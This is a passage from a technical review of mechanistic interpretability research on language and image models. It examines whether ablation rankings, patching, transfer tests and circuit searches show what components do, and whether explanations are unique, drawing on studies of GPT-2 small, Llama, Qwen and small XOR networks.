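| Scoring method | 7 (one failed to run) | 70.2% |
| Threshold for circuit size | 3 | 70.7% |
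| Type of corrupted prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

The most common statement, covering 41.1% of circuits, was that many components, mainly in early layers, are responsible for the behaviour. The second most common, at 28.5%, was that a few components, mainly in late layers, are responsible. No single choice accounts for most of the disagreement, so standardising the replacement value alone would do little to reduce it.

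However, much of the disagreement comes from circuit size and need not involve any change in ranking. About 60% of the circuits had either 10 or 10,000 connections. The top 10 connections in a ranking could be mostly in late layers while the top 10,000 are mostly in early ones, so both of the common statements could come from one ranking. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and looked only at the layers, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. Random circuits of matching sizes disagreed in 38.2% of pairs, so the searches found something about the model, but not enough to settle where the behaviour takes place.

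These percentages describe Mahale's grid, not the chance that two researchers would disagree. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 52.3% produced no circuit that met the threshold, and over half of the circuits that did meet it came from just one of the four evaluation measures. The study also covers only one model and one task.

One objection, based on the work of Bayat Makou and colleagues, is that the searches may pick different members of a family of equivalent circuits. The statements would then differ even though the circuits do the same thing. Mahale replies that the circuits behave differently. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of prompts, but circuits with their accuracy would agree almost that often by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

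This is good evidence against the circuits being interchangeable, but weaker evidence that they use different mechanisms. A third of the circuits had only 10 connections, and circuits that small were right about 51% of the time, which is close to guessing between two names. Guesses would not agree more often than chance even if the circuits contained parts of the same mechanism. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 for the larger, more accurate circuits, which is harder to explain by guessing. However, incomplete versions of one mechanism could still fail on different prompts.

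### What agreement between measures establishes

When several measures rank the same component first, we can be more confident that its rank doesn't depend on one replacement value or one way of averaging. In the backup case, for example, A ranks above B by direct effect (1 and 0), ablation (0.3 and 0), ablation with the other component already removed (1 and 0.7) and Shapley value (0.65 and 0.35). A therefore leads on these prompts whichever of the four measures we use. We learn much less about B from this agreement, because its score ranges from 0 to 0.7.

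Agreement between measures is less informative if they share a weakness. When either of two components is enough for the task, zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation can all give both a score of 0, because each method leaves the other component in place. Agreement among the four then adds no evidence beyond a single result. Comparing measures that fail in different ways is more informative, even when they disagree. For example, the gap between the name movers' direct effects and their ablation effects reveals the compensation.

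Two full rankings can also correlate highly while disagreeing at the top. With 156 components, as in Li and Janson's comparison, reversing the order of the top ten would lower a perfect rank correlation only to 0.9995. Researchers who want to interpret the leading components should therefore compare the top of the lists directly. Even an exact match there is evidence only about what happens when those components are removed, not about what each one does.

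## Does a high rank show what a component does?

A component's role is the operation it performs. Evidence about roles usually comes from sources other than importance scores, such as which inputs activate the component or what researchers can read from its activation. A unit can respond mainly to pictures of dogs without its removal making the network worse at recognising dogs, and vice versa. If both are true of a unit, we might reasonably call it a dog detector, but that may still not be its role.

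### Selective units in image classifiers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether image classifiers depend most on the units that respond to a single class of image. A unit here is a neuron or, in a convolutional network, a filter. For each unit they calculated:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5, and one that responds only to dogs has a selectivity of 1. They measured a unit's importance by fixing its output at zero and recording how much the network's error on test images rose.

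Selectivity and importance were only weakly related. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation was 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units made little difference. In an 11-layer network for small photographs, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues point out that their selectivity index gives a low value to a unit with a little information about every class, but a measure that counts such information gave similar results. They did not test selectivity for features smaller than a class, such as textures.

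In a reply, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) show how much this result depends on the output measure. They removed one unit that responds to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss on one of 365 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points. Across units, selectivity predicted the drop in accuracy on the worst-hit class well but the drop in overall accuracy poorly.

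The bed unit has an unusually clear role, because the classes whose accuracy drops without it are the ones in which beds matter. A ranking by overall accuracy would still place it low. So a low rank is not evidence that a component has no role if the output measure averages over many inputs for which that role is irrelevant.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. One network lost no accuracy when they reduced its selectivity by a factor of 2.5, and only about 2% when they reduced it almost to zero. A network can therefore learn to classify images without selective units. But an ordinary network may still use its selective units, since the penalty may have led training to a different solution.

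### A neuron that ranks first on every question

A component can also rank high on every input without carrying information about how the inputs differ. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), the small language model Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question, mainly by the effect of setting them to zero at the last token of the prompt, and measured the correct letter's logit minus the other letter's.

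By the usual tests, these neurons look like the part of the network that supplies the answer:

- Setting all 12 to zero lowered the lead by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons from the same layers made almost no difference.
- Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Adding up the neurons' single effects explained about 99% of the variance in the subsets' effects, and no pair had a notable interaction.
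- Neuron 692 in layer 14 had the largest single effect on all ten questions, and still did when the two options changed places.
- The neurons selected on these questions also lowered the lead by 24% on ten new questions.

Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the lead changed by about 1% at most, whether or not the other question had the same correct letter.

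This is because the activations hardly vary. A typical activation has a size of 2.53 but differs by only 0.12 from the neuron's average on the other questions, so a swap changes it about 5% as much as zero ablation does. If the effect is proportional to the change, a swap should alter the lead by about 5% of 27%, or 1.3%, which is close to what Yavuz found.

A nearly constant activation also explains the stable rank. If neuron 692's output is almost the same on every question, removing it should do similar damage each time, so it can easily rank first on all ten. But that output can't depend on whether the question is about France or Sweden. A constant push towards "A" also could not by itself favour the right answer, because it would help when A is correct and hurt when B is correct. More plausibly, the neuron strengthens a preference that other components have produced.

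The selection method made such a result likely. As the earlier comparison of replacement values showed, zero ablation gives high scores to components with a large constant output, so a ranking based on swaps would probably have found different neurons. The neurons selected by zero ablation may also carry information that all the questions share, such as that the answer should be a letter. Swapping in values from prompts with another format would test this. In Yavuz's second study, on two-step questions, values from other questions did disrupt the answers, so the swap test can detect information that differs between questions.

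Other components show the same pattern more strongly. Some language models have a few entries in the residual stream with extremely large values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that setting these to zero left two models with an average accuracy of about 37% on a set of tests, while fixing them at their average values left accuracies of 69% and 72%. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) explains that if replacing a value with its average barely changes a model's performance, the value is probably a constant that does not depend on the input.

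### Top-ranked heads that mix a concept with its format

Even when a component's output varies with the input, it may not vary in the way its supposed role would predict. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) studied how four language models infer a relation, such as "opposite of", from examples in the prompt. The study presented seven relations in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice.

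Researchers ranked the attention heads in four models in two ways. For the causal ranking, they used activation patching. They took a head's average output on prompts with proper examples, inserted it while the model processed prompts with scrambled examples, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. For the concept ranking, they scored how closely the similarities between a head's outputs matched the relation the prompts illustrated, regardless of the prompts' format. In all four models, the two rankings had no top-five heads in common, and their top 20 shared between zero and four heads.

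To find out what the two sets of heads carry, Opiełka and colleagues added up the outputs of the top heads in each ranking. The sum for the causal heads is called a function vector. They then added these vectors to the residual stream on prompts that mix antonyms with translations into French. In one example the prompt ends with "salty", and Llama-3.1-70B would normally translate it. The table shows which token gained most when the vectors came from antonym prompts in each format:

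| Format of the antonym prompts | Vector from the causal heads | Vector from the concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49 points) |
| Open-ended, French | a fragment of a French word (+31 points) | "sweet" (+54 points) |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53 points) | "sweet" (+35 points) |

The other formats showed that the causal heads carry the language and layout of the answer as well as "opposite of", which English prompts alone would not have shown. The same pattern held more generally, though less clearly. Vectors from the causal heads had larger effects when the formats matched, and vectors from the concept heads were more consistent when the formats differed. Calling the causal heads "antonym heads" would be wrong, even though they matter most for producing the answer.

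### Moving a head's output to another prompt

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, turns this kind of check into a stress test. The question is whether a head that seems to tell the model which operation to carry out still does so in a different prompt. The test involves four properties:

- **Necessity:** setting the head's output to zero lowers the probability of the right answer more on one kind of task than on any other.
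- **Decodability:** a simple classifier can tell from the head's output what the prompt asks for.
- **Reversibility:** after the head's removal, restoring its normal output at the positions of the prompt repairs most of the damage.
- **Transfer:** inserting the head's output from a prompt that asks for one operation makes the model carry out that operation on a prompt that asks for another.

Quirke tested Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and times, with factual questions as a control. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, a screen found five heads whose removal clearly harmed one task most. Classifiers identified the task from these heads' outputs with 76% to 93% accuracy. But they did as well or better with random heads from the same layers, so being able to decode the task from the selected heads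 does little to explain why those heads matter.

Qwen's head 0 in layer 0 looked like a good candidate for a head specialized in the time questions. Removing it together with the four other selected heads did nearly four times as much damage to those questions as to any other task. Restoring the head's output at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage from its removal, while restoring the output at the answer positions repaired only 6%.

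To test transfer, Quirke took the head's output from a question that requires adding hours and inserted it into a matching question that requires subtracting them. This made the addition question's answer about 3.4 times as probable. When the output came from another subtraction question instead, that question's answer became about 3.8 times as probable. Impossible answers also became more probable. The head's output therefore carried a good deal of information about the source prompt, and the results don't show that it carried the operation in particular.

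Quirke reports eight transfer tests on heads or sets of heads that had passed the other three checks:

| Model and task | Component | Damage repaired at the prompt positions | Change in log-probability of the source prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | layer 0, head 0 | 82% | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | layer 0, head 5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | layer 8, head 11 | 95% | −0.210 |
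| Llama, comparisons | layer 6, head 4 | 104% | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | layer 25, head 12 | 102% | +0.001 |
| Mistral, dates | top five heads | 98% | −0.006 |
| Mistral, comparisons | layer 8, head 1 | 95% | +0.126 (controls similar) |
| Mistral, comparisons | top five heads | 83% | +0.088 (controls similar) |

All eight failed. Five had no effect or moved the answer the wrong way, and the controls for the other three had similar effects. The failures are not all independent, because each set of five includes the single head listed above it. The full test with matched controls covers only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation task. Two of the six single heads are in the first layer, where a head can read only the original tokens, so they were unlikely to carry a worked-out choice of operation.

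### Does a failed transfer refute the role?

One reply is that the head's output does specify the operation, but the new prompt outweighs its effect. If the prompt asks for the time three hours before five o'clock, the word "before" is still there after the swap, and every other head can respond to it. The transfer test then fails because the other heads still determine the answer, just as ablating one of two redundant components may have no effect because the other still does the same job.

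Quirke's control experiments support this reply. Adding a function vector for a comparison task to Qwen's residual stream raised the success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but never succeeded when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The vector clearly carried usable information about the task, but a test with an explicit competing instruction would not have detected it.

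Editing the residual stream can override an instruction in some networks. Quirke trained a small transformer on addition and subtraction from three random seeds. In one of the three networks, adding a vector to the residual stream switched the operation in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the best random vector. The other two networks had no such compact signal. Mohapatra and Bassett also overrode explicit instructions in larger models by editing the residual stream. But both edits acted on the whole stream, so they don't show that replacing one head's output should be enough.

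The test also suits only some roles. Patching copies a head's output from one prompt into another, but not the operation that produced it. If a name mover wrote "Mary" on the first prompt, patching carries "Mary" to the second prompt, not the instruction to copy a name. Similarly, a head that helps add two numbers might write part of their sum. Patching that output into another prompt would not make the model add the numbers there, even though the head takes part in addition.

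A failed transfer is therefore good evidence that a head's output is not enough to select the operation in a new prompt, but much weaker evidence that the head does not contribute to the selection. Quirke similarly says that the failures do not prove that the models have no portable signal. Still, necessity, decodability and reversibility together were not enough to show that they have one.

### Selecting heads by their apparent role

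Researchers can also start from the apparent role and ask whether the model needs the heads that seem to have it. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, did this with Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Biologists have used attention between genes in such models as a guide to which genes regulate which. Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 heads by how well their attention recovered known regulatory pairs, then removed heads and measured how well the model's attention predicted which genes change when experimenters suppress another gene. The score was an AUC, with a normal value of 0.704:

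| Heads removed | Drop after removing the top-ranked heads | Drop after removing random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000 | 0.0029 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.0071 |
| 50 | 0.0021 | 0.0002 |

The drops for 10 and 20 random heads were statistically significant, but none of the drops for the top-ranked heads were. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads matter less than random ones. However, all the drops were tiny, and with 50 heads the drop was larger for the top-ranked heads than for random ones.

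The output measure may also have guaranteed part of the result. Removing every head in layer 14 left the AUC exactly unchanged, and so did removing the MLP blocks in layers 13 to 15. We would expect this if the predictions came from attention in layer 13, because later components cannot affect it. Attention in that layer also has the same AUC with nothing removed, 0.704. Known regulation was easiest to recover from the late layers, so some of the top-ranked heads may have had no way to influence the score. They did influence the model's own output, since replacing their attention with uniform attention changed the logits 23 times as much as doing the same to random heads.

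The same study also provides a better reason to doubt the label. Variation in a gene's activity between cells predicted the affected genes with an AUC of 0.881, and adding attention scores to such simple measures did not improve the prediction. Attention can therefore match known biology without giving more information about what happens when a gene is suppressed.

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) found larger differences in 17 language models that had to continue patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next symbol is B. While comparing heads with recordings of human brain activity, the researchers identified "novelty heads", which attend to the symbol that occurs only once. Removing 800 of Llama-3.1-70B's 5,120 heads, starting with the most novelty-like, lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, even though the symbol that novelty heads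 attend to is the answer in the example above. Removing 800 random heads usually lowered accuracy to below 50%, and removing the 800 with the largest patching effects lowered it to zero.

The novelty heads may still contribute to the task, even though removing them did less damage than removing a random set. A random set of 800 heads will include about 16% of the heads the task depends on, and a set chosen by attention pattern may include fewer. Nearly half of the heads in these models fit the novelty profile, so those that remained could also have made up for some of the loss. Still, the experiment shows that attending to the answer is poor evidence that a head supplies it.

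### Evidence for a role

Researchers who claim that a component has a particular role need to specify what it writes for a given input, because the damage from ablating it doesn't by itself show which function it performs. They can then test that function by controlling what the component receives, as Wang and colleagues did when they fed names directly to the name movers. They also need to check how much of the component's effect the function explains, as McDougall and colleagues did for copy suppression.

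The second requirement is a control that changes the proposed content and little else. Suppose that a head is said to carry the operation a prompt asks for, and that its output is strong enough to change the answer. Swaps from different prompts should then have different results:

| Source of the inserted output | If the head carries only the operation | If it carries the prompt's wording and numbers | If it is constant |
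|---|---|---|---|
| Same operation, different numbers | no change | answer shifts | no change |
| Different operation, same numbers | answer to the other operation | little change, or a shift that follows the wording | no change |

Zero ablation could lower the score in all three cases, so it could not distinguish them. A random-neuron control would not help either, because it shows only that the chosen component matters more than most. If the head's output may be too weak by itself, researchers can repeat the swaps on prompts that do not specify the operation, or replace the outputs of the suspected backups at the same time.

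A claim about a component's role should also make correct predictions about new inputs on which competing explanations disagree. Yavuz's neurons had much the same effect on new capital questions, but a constant signal would too, so this result did not support any claim about what information the neurons carry. New formats were a much better test of the function vectors, because "opposite of" and "opposite of, in this format" predict different tokens there. For the bed unit, the useful prediction is that removing it will harm the network's performance on new photographs of bedrooms but not on those of waterfalls.

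Researchers can find this kind of evidence for low-ranked components too. If they look for roles only among the top components in an ablation ranking, they will miss components like the backup heads in GPT-2 small, however carefully they test.

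## If different sets of components produce the same behaviour, is there one mechanism?

Even if an account of what some components do passes many tests, a different set of components might also pass them. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data could have come from only one setting of its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to mechanistic explanations, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a given set of criteria. They count two explanations as incompatible if both explain the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification, but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A description of a network's layers and a description of its neurons would not conflict in this sense, because they simplify the network to different degrees.

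### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues chose networks so small that they could check almost every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, a function that equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR in different ways, such as "at least one input is 1, but not both" or "only the first input is 1, or only the second is". To find out how this network computes it, they used two strategies that researchers also apply to larger models.

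One strategy is to find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. A study using this strategy ran every possible circuit without the rest of the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, there were 535.8 ways to label every neuron in a circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fit the neuron's activations, or 45,543 across all 85 circuits.

The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that hold its intermediate results. To test a match, the researchers changed an intermediate result in the algorithm to its value on another input, made the corresponding change in the neurons, and checked whether both gave the same output. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with some for each.

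When the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match for an algorithm. Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, but the number no longer clearly fell after four gates.

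The XOR network performs one fixed series of calculations on any input, so the count of 45,543 does not mean that it computes its answer in that many ways. The counts show that the criteria are easy to meet. XOR has only four input combinations, apart from some noise that the researchers added, and a circuit passes if it gets them right. Adding an unneeded connection to a perfect circuit may therefore produce another. Choosing the smallest circuit would remove such variants, but Méloux and colleagues report that they could not single out one explanation by simplicity in their experiments.

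Their networks are also far smaller than any language model. They trained a somewhat larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, but could search only its final part, where the hidden layers have three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. They think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why it would.

### Why the smallest circuit can be the wrong one

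*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a simple network in its appendix. The input X is 0 or 1, components A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one copy is 1. This is the earlier case in which either component suffices, so each has an ablation effect of 0.

The usual test of a circuit sets everything outside it to 0 and compares the output with the full network's. A alone, B alone, and A and B together all pass perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves A and B tied, and no rule that treats them equally can break the tie, because swapping them doesn't change the network. It also rejects the circuit with both components, which is the only one that describes the whole network.

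Changing one component at a time separates the candidates. A circuit that leaves out a component predicts that changing it has no effect:

| Test | Full network | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | X | X | X | X |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |

Only the circuit with both components agrees with the full network in every row. The appendix's proof sets a component to 1, but setting one to 0 also works under the same rules. The two ablation effects of 0 therefore show that neither component is the only route. If A were, setting it to 0 would have removed the output.

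If at least one candidate passes every test, adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that fit. But the researcher has to know which tests to add. This example has only two components to change, while in a large network the alternative routes may be unknown and may depend on the prompt.

The same reasoning applies to importance rankings. Once researchers fix the network, the prompts, the intervention and the output measure, a component's score has only one correct value, so it is identifiable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes this score from the claim that the mechanism is located in a high-scoring component. The mechanism's location is not identifiable if several routes are each sufficient to produce the behaviour.

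### Low-overlap circuits in GPT-2 small

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for alternative circuits in a trained language model. Their main test was the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. They trained an on/off switch for each connection between components, favouring circuits that gave the right answer, used few connections, and left the rest of the network unable to do the task. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Each circuit had to work with all other connections set to zero.

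On the indirect-object task, the two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both ranked the correct name above the alternative on every prompt. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either circuit. On grammar and code tasks, pairs of circuits shared 5% to 11%. The penalty contributed to the low overlap, since two searches without it, run from different random starts, shared 18.5% on the indirect-object task.

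Chen and colleagues conclude that such circuits are all active during a normal run and that each supports the task independently, unlike backups that respond only to damage, but their figures seem to support a more limited conclusion.

The circuits differ mainly in the connections between their components. They share 64.2% of the components that appear in either circuit, and each uses about 70% of all components. Researchers who compared only the components would therefore see much less disagreement than those who compared the connections.

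Each circuit can do the task in isolation, but neither can do it in the full model once the other is removed. Removing the first circuit's connections lowered accuracy to 46%, about what guessing between the two names would give, even though the remaining network contained 93% of the second circuit's connections. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the second circuit works only when most of the other connections are inactive.

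#### A core of eleven connections

Twenty searches with the penalty found circuits that all shared 11 connections. Each circuit contained about 3% of the model's connections, so twenty random circuits of that size would almost certainly have shared none. The 11 shared connections alone gave the right answer on more than 90% of prompts. The circuits therefore seem to have a small common core that produces much of the behaviour.

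Chen and colleagues reduced this core to three connections that still achieved 86.7%. The connections run from the input to the first MLP block, then to L10H7, and then to the output. L10H7 is the copy-suppression head, which normally lowers the correct name's logit, so its central role in a circuit that gets the answer right is surprising.

The wiring suggests an explanation. The chain enters L10H7 through its value input, which determines what the head writes. The inputs that determine where the head attends are zero at every position, so it should attend equally to every position. The head lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to, so it should lower "John", which occurs twice in the prompt, more than "Mary", which occurs once. That leaves "Mary" ahead. If so, the circuit solves the task without the step in which name movers find and copy "Mary". In that case, a circuit can give the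 right answers in isolation even though its main head behaves quite differently in the full model.

Chen and colleagues argue that even this core contains nothing indispensable, but the evidence is mixed. Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy above 99%, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This is puzzling because the connections form a single chain, which removing one already breaks. Removing all three from the circuits found earlier lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%, and new searches that could not use any of the three found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full task. These searches did find good circuits when all prompts had the two names in the same order, but a circuit can succeed on those prompts by always choosing the name in a fixed position, without detecting which name occurs twice.

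#### Stricter criteria, more overlap

The overlap also depended on what the circuits had to reproduce. Chen and colleagues repeated the search with another method, Edge Pruning. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their connections when circuits only had to rank the right name above the wrong one, and 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens. As in the example with two sufficient routes, a stricter requirement allowed less variation between explanations.

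#### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that low-overlap circuits exist. It treats each connection as adding a fixed amount to the logits on each prompt, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its connections' effects. These sums fall within a limited range, which the proof divides into small cells:

number of cells ≤ (cells per logit)^D, where D = number of prompts × number of logits per prompt

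If there are more possible circuits than cells, at least two circuits must fall into the same cell, so they have nearly the same effect. With a large enough surplus of circuits, some pair in the same cell also has little overlap. If the correct answer leads by a margin γ and a circuit changes each logit by less than γ/2, the answer stays the same.

The counting step works only for small sets of prompts. The proof uses one connection per head or MLP block, so GPT-2 small has 156 connections and at most 2^156 circuits. Each logit at least doubles the bound on the number of cells. With one logit per prompt and 157 prompts, the bound is at least 2^157, so the proof no longer guarantees a match, though low-overlap circuits might still exist.

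The proof depends even more on the margin assumption. Two circuits in the same cell have similar effects, but both could be far from the full model and give the wrong answer. The proof rules this out by assuming that a circuit's logits stay within the margin of the full model's. That comes close to assuming that the circuits are faithful, which the theorem is supposed to prove.

Local linearity is also doubtful for circuits that leave out about 96% of the connections, since linear estimates work best for small changes. An additive model has no interactions, so it cannot describe backups or saturation. The case for low-overlap circuits therefore depends on the experiments.

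### Alternative sets of heads and neurons

Different searches can also select different heads. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) attached an adjustable gate to every attention head in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They kept each model's weights fixed and trained only the gates to improve its predictions on a task, repeating the training with ten random seeds. They counted a head as facilitating if its gate stayed at least half open despite slight pressure to close it.

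On syntax questions, about a quarter of the heads were facilitating with any given seed. Depending on the model, 68% to 73% were facilitating with at least one seed, but only 0.7% to 1.5% with every seed. Picking a quarter of the heads at random for each seed would select about 95% of them at least once and almost none every time, so the results are closer to random selection than to a fixed set.

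The results were more stable for mathematics. About half of the heads were facilitating, and 18% to 38% were facilitating with every seed, compared with about 0.2% expected from random selection. So the choice of heads is much less arbitrary for some tasks than for others.

Nam and colleagues conclude that these models contain several sufficient sets of heads with little overlap, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. The variation between seeds fits this conclusion. But good predictions show only that a set of heads is sufficient, and two sets could produce good predictions through different operations.

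One response to such variation is to keep only the stable parts of a circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) keeps components whose inclusion provably would not change if a limited number of examples in the dataset changed. This protects against circuits that reflect an accident of sampling, but a stable circuit may not be the only one that produces the behaviour. If two routes are each sufficient, a search that always removes components in the same order could keep the same route on every dataset.

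#### Separate groups of neurons that change an answer

Yavuz tested alternatives exhaustively for groups of 12 neurons, using questions that require two steps. For example, answering "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" (Scar) requires first identifying the main character (Simba). While a model processed the full question, Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with their values from a question about the first step alone. In most cases the model then ranked "Simba" above "Scar". Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

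Yavuz then measured the effects of all 4,096 subsets of each group. A few neurons were often enough, and many groups contained two subsets with no neuron in common that each changed the answer:

| Model | Questions on which the full group changed the answer | Questions with separate sufficient subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

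Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the correct answer led by less than 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz calls this result exploratory because the 4-logit cut-off came from inspecting the Qwen results and the questions also differed in other ways.

The same pattern could arise if the neurons' effects simply add up. Suppose that replacing any one of the 12 neurons lowers the lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2.5, replacing any six neurons changes the answer, so two groups with no neurons in common can each change it. If the lead is 4, changing the answer takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine share at least six. Only the size of the lead differs between the two cases. In Yavuz's data, adding up the neurons' single effects explained 84% to 90% of the variance between subsets, depending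 on the model, so addition plausibly explains much of the result.

The separate subsets are weak evidence that the neurons can replace one another. Yavuz identified them by the change in logits and didn't check what text the models would produce. Four subsets of four neurons did make Qwen write "Simba" for the Lion King question, but all four contained the same two neurons. The experiment also shows which neurons can push the model towards a wrong answer, and these may not be the neurons that normally produce the right one.

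### Does an explanation have to be unique?

#### Non-uniqueness as a failure of explanation

One view is that an explanation is no longer convincing if an incompatible one passes the same tests. A researcher who reports one of two equally good circuits as the mechanism has chosen arbitrarily, perhaps through a random seed or the order of a search. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a related point about realism, the view that a network implements a particular algorithm that researchers should try to find. Even if such an algorithm exists, researchers can't claim to have found it until the evidence singles it out.

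This is a strong objection to calling a circuit "the" mechanism just because it is small and sufficient. GPT-2 small has many small, sufficient circuits, and the three-connection circuit may not use the operation that normally produces the answer. But the objection is to the evidence, and the network may still have a definite mechanism. One further kind of test settled the example with two routes, and stricter criteria made the circuits found by Edge Pruning more alike. It is uncertain how far such methods can narrow the possibilities, since Méloux and colleagues still found many explanations with a test that intervenes on intermediate results.

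#### Roles that different components can fill

Another view defines the mechanism by the roles that components play, not by which components play them. In biology, Edelman and Gally (2001) use the term degeneracy for the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function. For example, different three-letter codes in DNA can specify the same amino acid. In the indirect-object task, the mechanism might be to detect the repeated name, direct attention away from it, and copy the other name, whichever heads carry out these steps.

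Experiments that measured the shared function provide the best support for this idea. Tigges and colleagues found that the steps of this algorithm persisted during training while individual heads lost or gained roles. Bayat Makou and colleagues could exchange activations between prompts that had produced different circuits. The name movers and their backups also fit the idea, since both copy names.

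In the studies of low-overlap circuits, gated heads and separate groups of neurons, the researchers measured whether each set of components gave the right answer, preserved performance or changed an answer. None of these measurements shows that two sets perform the same steps, so a shared role is only an assumption. Two different algorithms matched the XOR network's output perfectly, so we can't infer the steps from the output alone.

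A direct test would transfer an intermediate result from one set of components to the other. Suppose two circuits both detect the repeated name. Replacing the first circuit's signal that "John" is repeated with the second's should leave the rest of the first circuit working. Inserting the second's signal that "Mary" is repeated should make the first circuit answer "John". If the circuits encode the signal differently, the researcher would first have to find a translation between them, and a very flexible translation could create a match that the network doesn't use.

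Degeneracy is also a reason to test more varied prompts. Edelman and Gally stress that degenerate elements can perform the same function in one context and different functions in another. Two heads that are interchangeable on the indirect-object task could therefore have different effects on other prompts, so researchers who claim that the heads fill the same role should say which prompts the claim covers.

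#### Explanations as tools for prediction and control

Some researchers think an explanation needs only to predict what a network will do and help people change it. On this view, two good explanations are no more of a problem than two formulations of classical mechanics. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying entities but make the same experimental predictions.

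The comparison holds only if the explanations agree on the predictions that matter. If routes A and B are each sufficient for a behaviour, "A alone" and "B alone" both predict every normal output. But someone who relied on "A alone" and ablated A to remove the behaviour would find it unchanged. Either of the low-overlap circuits in GPT-2 small would be more useful for removing a behaviour, because removing the circuit's connections stops the model from doing the task.

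Control can also be specific to one question. In Yavuz's experiment, the 12 neurons selected for a question typically lowered the correct answer's lead by 1.5 to 1.9 times its original size, more than enough to change the answer. When Yavuz rephrased the question, the effects of the different subsets ranked in nearly the same order. On other two-step questions, the same neurons typically lowered the lead by only 9% to 18%. They are useful for changing one answer, but studying them explains little about how the model answers two-step questions in general.

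Good predictions should also be compared with those from a network that hasn't learned the behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an experiment in which simple classifiers were trained to tell from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. The classifiers did better than guessing at every layer, but a statistical test could not distinguish their accuracy at any layer from that of classifiers trained on copies of BERT with random weights.
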